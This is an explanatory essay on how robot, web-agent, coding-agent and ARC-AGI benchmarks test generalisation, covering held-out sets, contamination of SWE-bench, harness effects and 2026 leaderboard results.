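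*MemoryVLA++* (2026) separates the effects of model design and training data by testing one design with and without LIBERO-Plus data in its training. The model scored 73.1 per cent on LIBERO-Plus when trained only on ordinary LIBERO, and 82.7 per cent when its training included LIBERO-Plus data. Published comparisons sometimes mix these two conditions. For example, the score for OpenVLA-OFT in *Kairos* matches that of the version Fei and colleagues trained on changed scenes, so it is little evidence of how the original model handles changes it has not practised.

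Other improvements did not need such practice. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, started from a robot model that learned to generate an image of the near future along with its movements. They had it predict a compact description of the future camera image instead, and kept the architecture, data and amount of training the same. Its success rate rose by about 4 points on ordinary LIBERO, to 96.8 per cent, and by almost 15 points on a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, from 65.3 to 80.0 per cent. Since the training data was the same, the new objective must have helped the model learn something that carries over better to changed scenes. This is good evidence of wider generalisation, although the changes were still mostly of familiar kinds.

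RageVLA is a harder case to judge. Singh and Kanjilal generated more than 130,000 training demonstrations by moving and rotating LIBERO's objects at random, transferring tasks to other rooms and surfaces, and rewording instructions. They also gave the model a list of the visible objects and their positions. They did not use LIBERO-PRO's layouts. On LIBERO-PRO, RageVLA averaged 72 per cent and π0.5 averaged 53 per cent. With swapped objects, their success rates were 59 and 21 per cent.

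To check whether the model was only replaying movements, the researchers shuffled the positions in its list without changing the camera images. Success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent in LIBERO's original layouts, where replaying a memorised movement would have worked best. The model was therefore acting on the positions it received.

RageVLA did worst where its training had not varied enough. The researchers never changed the objects' colours or textures in training, and on LIBERO's long tasks with objects that looked different, RageVLA succeeded 45 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for π0.5. This suggests that varied training made it robust to moved objects but not robust in general. Singh and Kanjilal do not claim that it generalises beyond LIBERO.

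With APT, Xu and colleagues tried to stop models ignoring instructions without collecting new data. APT first trains the part of the model that controls the arm to connect images with movements, and introduces instructions only afterwards. It averaged 27 per cent success on LIBERO-PRO's swapped objects and new goals, compared with 11 per cent for π0.5. The π0.5 figure may be too low, because in the independent rerun with correct instructions, π0.5 succeeded 27 per cent of the time with swapped objects and 26 per cent with new goals, which would erase APT's lead.

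An experiment on a real robot comes closer to testing broad generalisation. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained three models on pairs of skills and objects, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back. They then swapped the pairs, for example by asking the robot to rotate the banana. All three models were almost perfect on the training pairs, but only the researchers' own model, w²VLA, reliably applied a skill to the other object. It could also apply skills to objects that were not in the demonstrations.

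The training pairs were underspecified in the same way as CoinRun, since a model could learn "if the instruction mentions a carrot, rotate it" without ever connecting the rotation with the word "rotate". w²VLA avoids this because its designers built it to separate where the object is from what to do with it. In Chollet's terms, this is a useful prior. w²VLA does transfer to new combinations, but its designers had foreseen exactly this kind of transfer.

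Singh and Kanjilal also describe ASPIRE, a system in which a language model writes a robot program for each task and debugs it on practice layouts. It does very well on LIBERO-PRO's swapped objects and new goals. Its score is not directly comparable with the other models' scores, because it can practise each task and uses different camera information. Of the several language models its developers tried, the two most successful took roughly an hour and cost 12 to 18 dollars per task. Chollet's proposed tests would allow such practice but count it against the score.

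### When a local test is enough

A local test is the right one when a system will be used under the conditions it was trained for. A factory robot that takes parts from a fixed tray under a fixed camera may never need to find a part anywhere else. Similarly, a program with hard-coded steps for one website works until the site changes.

A shortcut can even be the better choice under such conditions. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 and RageVLA on 200 trials of ordinary LIBERO tasks that involve picking up different objects. π0.5 succeeded every time and RageVLA 96.5 per cent of the time. When the objects were swapped, RageVLA's success rate stayed at 96.5 per cent, while π0.5's fell to 19.5 per cent. Someone sure that the objects would never move would have good reason to choose π0.5.

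It is hard to be sure that conditions will stay the same. A cleaner might knock the camera, or a supplier might change the tray. The failure may also be hard to notice, because an agent following a shortcut can keep moving competently. The CoinRun agent still avoided every kind of obstacle as it ran past the coin, and the robot arm reached smoothly for a bottle that was no longer there.

Local tests also help to explain failures on broader tests. Phy-Q's networks may have failed the broader test because they never learned even the familiar templates. That can't explain the drops on LIBERO-PRO, because the models scored almost perfectly on ordinary LIBERO.

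A high local score does not show whether an agent learned the intended rule or a shortcut. An agent that goes to the coin and one that always goes right will both pass ordinary CoinRun, and RageVLA scores about as high on ordinary LIBERO as models that repeat old movements. To tell them apart, a tester has to change something that the intended rule depends on but the shortcut does not, or the reverse. Moving the coin and shuffling the list of object positions both do this. However, the tester first has to guess what the shortcut might be, and a shortcut that nobody has thought of can pass every such check.

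## What to hold out when testing web and software agents

Testers cannot think of every shortcut, but they can make shortcuts less useful by testing an agent on material unlike anything its developers could see. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made this a rule for language-model agents: the more general an agent's purpose, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. New images are enough to test an image classifier, which does one job, but a test of a web agent also needs new kinds of request, because the agent receives requests in ordinary language that nobody listed in advance.

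The rule matters partly because many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer who has seen them can write the answers into the agent's code. Kapoor and colleagues considered this a much more serious problem than test tasks appearing in a language model's training data.

### Four levels of generality

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality and name what a benchmark should hold out at each. They sort 17 agent benchmarks into these levels and check whether each benchmark has a suitable held-out set.

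| Purpose of the agent | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | School maths problems | New samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Booking flights, even after the website changes its layout | Samples from a shifted distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Anything a person might do on the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
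| Tasks in several domains | Browsing the web and controlling a robot | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

These levels only partly match Chollet's. Holding out samples from the same distribution tests local generalisation. A test on a shifted distribution can still be local if training densely covered similar shifts, as with the camera angles in LIBERO-Plus. Holding out whole tasks comes closest to testing broad generalisation. Holding out whole domains goes further, but it may not test extreme generalisation, because the new domains may have much in common with the old ones. Chollet also requires that developers not know the test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues address this separately, advising designers to consider keeping the test set secret.

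The audit counted benchmarks as having a suitable held-out set even if their designers had only planned one, but seven of the 17 had neither a held-out set nor plans for one. ALFWorld, the simulated household, had a held-out set that Kapoor and colleagues judged too easy for its purpose. It contained new rooms and new task instances, all from the same six types of task that agents practise. Kapoor and colleagues suggested holding out some of the task types. The researchers who trained agents on heating and tested them on cooling did this.

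The counts depend on what each benchmark was meant to test. The designers often had not said, so Kapoor and colleagues had to guess. If they had treated ALFWorld as a test of one task under changing conditions, it would have passed.

### STeP's hard-coded routines

Kapoor and colleagues used the agent STeP to show what can happen without held-out tasks. In mid-2024 STeP led the rankings on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. It completed 35.8 per cent of the tasks, over 10 percentage points more than the next-best agent.

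STeP's developers had written routines for the specific tasks in WebArena. For example, several tasks on the Reddit copy require the agent to open a user's profile, and STeP's routine did this by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. The routine would stop working if the site changed how it forms addresses. Such small risks add up when a task needs many routines. If an agent calls 20 routines and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of having broken, it will fail about a third of the time.

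STeP's developers wanted to build reusable routines for a fixed set of tasks known in advance, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that hard-coding was reasonable for that purpose. The score misleads only people who take it as a measure of how well STeP would handle other websites. Kapoor and colleagues therefore put the responsibility on benchmark designers, who can rule out a shortcut once, whereas readers would have to inspect every agent for it.

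They also predicted that STeP would do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites. They did not test this, but a routine for Reddit addresses clearly cannot help an agent book a train. By contrast, the developers of Phy-Q's hand-written agents programmed their strategies without seeing the test levels.

The figure of 35.8 per cent is uncertain. The Reddit copy limits how often a user can post, which affected 30 of its 129 tasks when STeP ran them one after another. In one log, the agent correctly reported that it could not post, and the evaluation recorded a success.

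### WebArena scores since 2024

Agents have since doubled STeP's score. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports 67.4 per cent in one configuration. Steel.dev, a software vendor, keeps a *WebArena* leaderboard that lists the original GPT-4 agent at 14.41 per cent and people at 78.24 per cent. In October 2026, the leaderboard listed OpAgent at 71.6 per cent. OpAgent combines Gemini 3 Pro with a separately trained model that locates items on the screen.

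Researchers have also repaired much of the scoring. Surfer 2's developers corrected 71 tasks with faulty labels, so their score and STeP's are not strictly comparable. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of 165 tasks, found that the format of an answer, or the point at which an agent stops, can change the score even when the agent achieves the same result. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), many researchers now use WebArena-Verified, which has checked tasks and answers and fixed scoring rules. *Web$hell* (2026) still had to leave out 23 of its 812 tasks because a copy of Wikipedia was unavailable.

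None of these repairs adds held-out tasks. WebArena-Verified keeps the original benchmark's setting, so a developer can still study its tasks and write a routine for each. A score of 71.6 per cent shows much more skill on these websites than 35.8 per cent, but the higher score is no better evidence of skill on other websites.

Some newer tests change the conditions. *WAREX* (2025) added network errors while an agent worked on WebArena, and the agent's success rate fell from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent. This tests the agent on a shifted distribution, with errors that also occur on real websites. *WebArena-Pro*, a 2026 benchmark with a broader range of applications, reports 37.0 per cent for its best agent, which runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lower score may reflect unfamiliar applications, but WebArena-Pro also requires agents to use audio and video, so its tasks may simply be harder.

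### Mind2Web's three test sets

Mind2Web was the only benchmark for a whole domain that passed the audit. It has over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, according to *Towards Omni-dimensional GUI Agent Navigation with Masked Trajectory Prediction* (2026). Each task pairs an instruction with a record of the steps that carry it out. An agent passes a step if it picks the right item on the page and takes the right action on it, such as clicking it or typing the correct text.

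Mind2Web has separate test sets for new tasks on familiar websites, new websites in familiar domains, and new domains. A "domain" in Mind2Web is an area of the web, such as information services. Kapoor and colleagues treat the whole web as one domain, so they count Mind2Web's held-out domains as held-out tasks. A new task in Mind2Web may be little more than another booking with different dates, which is a new instance in Chollet's terms.

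The table combines test set sizes from *Bel* (2026) with the step success rates, in per cent, that *GUICrafter* (2026) lists for three small models. All three had been *fine-tuned*, meaning trained further on examples of the task.

| What is new | Tasks | Average steps per task | ShowUI-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 177 | 7.6 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 60.8 |
| The website | 142 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 53.9 |
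| The domain | 694 | 5.9 | 35.2 | 43.2 | 56.4 |

If the first row is the local test and the last is the broad one, the models scored only 2 to 5 points lower on the broad test, whereas Phy-Q's networks lost more than half their score in most cases. The larger models also did slightly better on new domains than on new websites in familiar domains, although new domains should be further from the training data. One possible reason is that tasks in the new domains are shorter. Another is that search boxes and menus work much the same way across domains, so Mind2Web's domains may differ less than they appear to.

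Single-step success rates also made the agents look more capable than they were. If a model gets 60.8 per cent of steps right and its errors are independent, it will complete only about 2 per cent of tasks with 7.6 steps.

The names of the test sets do not guarantee that anything was held out. In its main experiment, *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) builds an agent's memory from the tasks in each test set and then evaluates the agent on the same tasks. The paper notes that "Cross-Domain" is only the name of a subset here. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) uses the three sets as intended and also holds out 12 of the 119 tasks in MiniWoB++, a collection of simple web exercises.

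A later version, Online Mind2Web, tests agents on live websites and scores whole tasks. Princeton HAL's leaderboard lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 28.33 per cent and GPT-5 at 42.33 per cent. By July 2026, Steel.dev listed a commercial agent at 97.0 per cent. The leaderboards may have judged success differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A single overall score also cannot separate results on familiar websites from results on unfamiliar ones.

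### When a model may have read the test

Mind2Web's held-out websites are new to an agent only in that its fine-tuning data did not include them. The agent's language model has usually been trained on a large part of the public web, which may include pages from those sites or even the benchmark itself. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* defines generalisability relative to the fine-tuning data. For example, an agent fine-tuned on Delta's website generalises if it can also book flights on Frontier's. This definition is usable, but it does not account for what the model learned before fine-tuning.

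Outsiders can seldom tell whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, because most leading developers do not publish their training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) instead searched large public collections of web text and found questions from many benchmarks, a problem researchers call *contamination*. Some benchmarks had taken their material from the internet, and in other cases a blog or paper had quoted a question as an example. Most of the affected entries also contained the answer.

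The best evidence of its effects comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real faults in public software projects. It contains 2,294 problem reports from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that engineers reviewed.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes from memory. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns, and used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced an exact fix for a fault in the web framework Django.

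A model that can recall a fix when questioned might still solve the problem by reasoning, but OpenAI describes one case in which the model seems to have relied on memory. The hidden tests for a Django problem required a setting called edit_only, which the problem report did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included both the setting and the Django version that introduced it, and its solution passed.

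Remembering a benchmark's official fixes helps an agent more when the tests are flawed. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes that differed from the official one in some detail the problem did not specify. An agent that reasons correctly may therefore fail tests that another agent can pass by remembering the official fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

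### How much of the score comes from memory

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much familiarity contributes. They first asked models about each problem in SWE-bench Verified without showing them the code. Every model they tested clearly recalled something specific about more than 65 per cent of the problems, and recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests for more than 18 per cent. The lower figure is more convincing, because a model that knows Django well might work out which file contains a fault without having seen the problem.

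They then disguised the code without changing what it did. They renamed files and functions, so "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", changed the order of definitions and rewrote some passages. They also reworded the problem reports. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model and problems | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8 | 35.6 |
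| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 problems with the strongest signs of recall | 56.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 problems newer than the model | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Renaming accounted for most of the drop in scores. Rewording the reports made almost no difference, so a tester who only paraphrases old questions will probably miss the problem. The models still solved most of the tasks they had solved before, which suggests that familiar names and layouts explain only part of their scores.

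Chen and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the disguise does not in itself make problems harder. But the row covers only about 19 solved problems. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on the older problems, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and a difference that small could easily be lost in random variation. The number of actions the model took is better evidence. It rose by 76 per cent when the older problems were disguised, but by only 8 per cent when the newer ones were.

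An agent's familiarity with Django is useful to someone who wants it to work on Django, but much less useful to a company whose code has never been public. Scores on disguised code are probably a better guide for that company.

### Fresh, private and purpose-written tasks

One remedy is to test on problems that people reported after the model's release, such as the SWE-rebench problems in the last row of the table. Chen and colleagues point out that such collections are small and cover fewer types of problem. They also become outdated quickly, since the next model may train on them. A new problem can still come from an old project whose code the model trained on.

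A model is less likely to have seen private code. SWE-bench Pro draws on both public and private projects, and in February 2026 OpenAI recommended its public part as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had found some contamination in the public part, but less often than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In eight months, however, the pass rate of leading models on the public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI's later review, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It now favours tasks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing. These cost more, and if they stay secret, outsiders cannot check them for the same flaws.

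Developers can also look for signs that an agent has memorised solutions and discard the affected problems. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens several versions of SWE-bench in this way before it reports its main scores. Any cases that the screening misses remain in the test. *SWE Atlas* compared successful solutions to its own tasks with the official ones and found little resemblance, which rules out word-for-word copying but not subtler help from memory.

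These remedies help keep the test unseen, but they don't make its tasks less similar to those in training. Fixing a fault reported yesterday in a Python project is still the kind of task that coding agents are constantly trained on. Even a completely secret set of such faults would mainly test local generalisation, and developers could prepare their agents for it by generating similar practice problems. Kapoor and colleagues suggested projects in other programming languages as a more demanding held-out set for SWE-bench.

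### Training in one domain and testing in another

Researchers can control part of an agent's experience by training it themselves in one environment and testing it in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning in five text-based environments. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's gains over its untrained version, in percentage points.

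| Training environment | Gain in the same environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items from Minecraft) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in others. Skills carried over much better within one environment, where training only on easy shopping tasks raised success on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 per cent.

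The effect of training varied widely between pairs of environments, which the averages don't show. Training on SearchQA raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1 per cent, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI lowered the shopping score to 10.3 per cent. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. Training in several environments in turn gave good results in all of them, but those environments no longer count as held-out domains.

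*Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that training a different model in one environment lowered its scores in others more often than it raised them. After training on WebShop, the model's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 25.8 to 10.8 per cent. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, cut its WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent. The model had already been trained on WebShop before this experiment, so part of the second drop is forgetting rather than a failure to generalise.

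Training in more realistic environments did not transfer better. Models trained on Sokoban did better in a simulated science laboratory than models trained on ALFWorld, which resembles the laboratory much more closely, though both did worse there than before training. Adding irrelevant details to the training text, such as the colour of a wall, often reduced the declines. With such details, the model trained on Sokoban scored 24.8 per cent on WebShop, compared with 15.0 per cent without them.

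General working habits may carry over more easily than knowledge of a particular environment. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) trained an agent on artificial websites and reports better results in every category of OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop software. Before training, the agent searched for the Spotify app and declared the job finished without installing it, but after training it completed the installation. Finishing a job and avoiding loops are useful in any program, so an agent can improve in this way without understanding unfamiliar software much better.

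All these experiments used fairly small models, and their "unseen" environments are mostly public benchmarks that may be described in the models' training data. Comparisons between domains can also mislead because some domains have harder questions. Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, tuned teams of language-model agents on one subject and tested them on others. A team tuned on legal questions scored 63.5 per cent on those and averaged 55.8 per cent on five other subjects, which Jang and Kim describe as a marked decline. But teams tuned on each of those five subjects averaged only 56.3 per cent on their own subject, so most of the decline reflects harder questions. A team tuned on true-or-false questions, however, scored below 1 per cent on law, detective puzzles and science because it could not produce other kinds of answer.

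## Testing agents on games their developers have not seen

Testers can avoid relying on public environments by inventing their own tasks and keeping them secret. Chollet did this in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, followed it with harder puzzles in 2025 (ARC-AGI-2) and unfamiliar games in 2026 (ARC-AGI-3). By November 2026, the best model scored above 95 per cent on all three, although its score on the games depended heavily on the software that connected it to them.

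### Why each ARC puzzle has its own rule

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to find the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs and apply it to a new input. The rule might be to delete everything except the largest shape in one puzzle, or to extend every line until it meets a wall in another.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test broad generalisation. A test of local generalisation comes with many training examples from the same distribution, but an ARC puzzle has only a handful of examples of its rule, and no other puzzle is meant to share that rule. The puzzles do not test extreme generalisation, because they all have the same format. They also require only *core knowledge*, meaning basic ideas such as that objects hold together and that one shape can be inside another.

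The rules are unique, so a system cannot pass by reusing a solution it memorised in training. The test puzzles are also private, which prevents developers from solving them in advance and writing the solutions into the system, as STeP's developers could with WebArena's tasks. A good score is therefore meant to show developer-aware generalisation.

These defences worked for about five years. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-coded operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with *test-time training*, adjusting a model's parameters during the test on each puzzle's examples. Late that year, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did so well that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called for people to update "all intuition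 about AI capabilities".

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used rules with several steps. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of them. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results* table.

### How a secret test can become a local one

A secret puzzle can still resemble thousands of puzzles that a model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on its games, describes how developers could make this happen. They ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them. A program checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. They repeat the process with the improved model until it has practised on millions of puzzles.

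If an agent trains on enough generated puzzles, nearly every private test puzzle will be close to one in its training data. The test then measures local generalisation by Chollet's definition, even if nobody has leaked the private puzzles.

How well this works depends on how many different rules there are. Suppose each puzzle's rule combines two steps from a list of 100. There are 10,000 possible rules, so a million random puzzles would cover each one about 100 times. With five steps there are 10 billion rules, and a million puzzles would cover at most 0.01 per cent of them. A model that solved most of the five-step puzzles would have to be combining familiar steps in unfamiliar ways, which is much better evidence of broad generalisation than solving the two-step puzzles.

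At least one team has openly used generated puzzles. NVIDIA's NVARC team, which won the 2025 competition, trained a small model on them and combined this with test-time training. Outsiders do not know how much the same method contributed to the high scores of leading commercial models.

The foundation believes that these models had such dense practice, "either incidentally or intentionally", and its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as digits. ARC's software displays each digit in a fixed colour, but the prompt included neither the colours nor the name ARC-AGI. The model's reasoning still contained the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours are correct, and randomly matching ten colours to ten digits would have only a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

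This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material, but weak evidence that the model was trained on large numbers of generated puzzles. The public ARC puzzles had been online for years, so a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages and program code. Knowing that 3 is green also does not help to find a puzzle's rule. The foundation reports that language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 unless they could reason or adapt during the test, so training on text about the puzzles is not enough to solve them.

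A more informative experiment would replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols and measure how far the score falls, much as Chen and colleagues disguised the code in SWE-bench. This would still show only how much the model depends on the familiar notation, because a model trained on millions of puzzles might translate the symbols and then solve the puzzle in its usual way.

The foundation concluded that keeping the private tasks secret was no longer enough and that they also had to differ in kind from the public ones. It built ARC-AGI-3 on this principle.

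### What an ARC-AGI-3 game is like

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions do not help.

Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. At launch, the prompt for AI models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covered only how to reply. The player has to experiment to find out which objects it controls, which ones matter and what ends a level. In PHYRE and Phy-Q, by contrast, the goal is always known.

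Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what it has learned. One game, *tu93*, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra play it with tools for running code, the model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for patrols.

The designers excluded anything that would reward cultural knowledge, including letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also avoided copying existing games and compared solution programs to check that their own games were distinct. To make winning by luck unlikely, they required that random play complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They exempted introductory levels, and random play completes the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

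There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses half of the private games, which it calls "semi-private", to test commercial models over the internet, and accepts a small risk of leaks. It reserves the other half for its annual competition. The public games are easier and share few mechanics with the private ones, so a developer who generated thousands of variations on them would mostly be training an agent on the wrong things. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, which gave developers much more to imitate.

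A developer could still generate a wide variety of new games in the same format and train a system on them. The foundation calls this *domain-specific overfitting* and tries to exclude systems prepared this way from its official results, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

### How people did

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game once, without instructions. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level.

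The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that every game has been solved by somebody, usually several people, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

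### Scoring by the number of actions

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level, the foundation takes the people who completed it and uses their median number of actions as the human baseline, *h*. If the agent completes the level in *a* actions, its score is:

Level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

An agent that matches the baseline scores 100 per cent, and one that needs twice as many actions scores 25 per cent. Because the ratio is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. The limit of 1.15 stops an agent from making up for several bad levels with one large shortcut. The paper gives the highest possible score for a level as 115 per cent, but the formula squares the limit, which gives about 132 per cent.

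Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Here is an invented example:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.3225 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0 |

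On level 1, *h* / *a* is 1.25, so the limit applies and the score is 1.15². On level 3, the agent took twice as many actions as people did. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 1.3225 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 27.2 per cent

The agent completed the first three of the five levels. Because the levels are weighted from 1 to 5, it could score at most (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent, however efficiently it played. The final result is the average over all games.

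In the foundation's example of the formula, an agent that takes 100 actions on a level where people need 10 scores 1 per cent. This agent would score zero in the official tests, because the foundation stops agents after five times the human number of actions to save money. An agent that finishes right at that limit scores 4 per cent.

This scoring is close to Chollet's 2019 proposal to count practice against the score, because an ARC-AGI-3 agent, unlike Phy-Q's networks, has to learn during the test. The score does not include the agent's thinking time or running cost. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on GPT-6 Astra's best run, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. It paid people about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

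### From below 1 per cent to 100 per cent

In March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent two weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before and translated some of them into algebra.

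All these scores come from ARC Prize's basic set-up, which it now calls the *standard harness*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, keeps its notes or reasoning, and carries out its actions. With the standard harness, the model can write notes for itself in its visible replies, but it loses its private reasoning after each move.

In September, ARC Prize also began testing models with a *provider adapter*, which uses memory features that the model's own developer offers. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. Later models show similar differences, in per cent:

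| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The standard scores for the three later models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's announcements of 4 December. ARC Prize's own table does not label the harness used for each score. Its score for Fable 5.2 is far above the standard one, so it presumably comes from the adapter.

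OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Many reports compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the two models had used different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still an eightfold increase in under two months.

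Even the standard scores are not perfectly comparable over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports a score of 1.5 per cent for that model, links to a change in the standard prompt. The new wording explicitly invites the model to write notes it will need later. A model tested in March might have done somewhat better with this hint, but the hint probably explains little of the rise to 62.7 or 81.2 per cent.

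At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve the games but to need many more actions than people. Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates and plans in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

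Models that do well on the older puzzles can still do badly on the games. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.6 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on the puzzles and 5.8 per cent on the games. Heavy practice on puzzles in the older format could explain the gap. But the games also require exploring and remembering hundreds of moves, so the models may have failed for reasons other than novelty.

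### The competition results of December 2026

In ARC Prize's annual competition, entrants build agents specially for ARC, and the agents run offline on limited hardware. Entrants know the format and the public games, but they cannot see the games that decide the result.

According to Faisal, the laboratory Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent. The winner of a small preview competition in 2025 scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It used a network that learned which actions changed the picture and then searched largely by trial and error. The preview used far fewer games, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

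On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, and three other teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. A model that small has little general knowledge to draw on, so its score probably reflects training aimed at this kind of puzzle.

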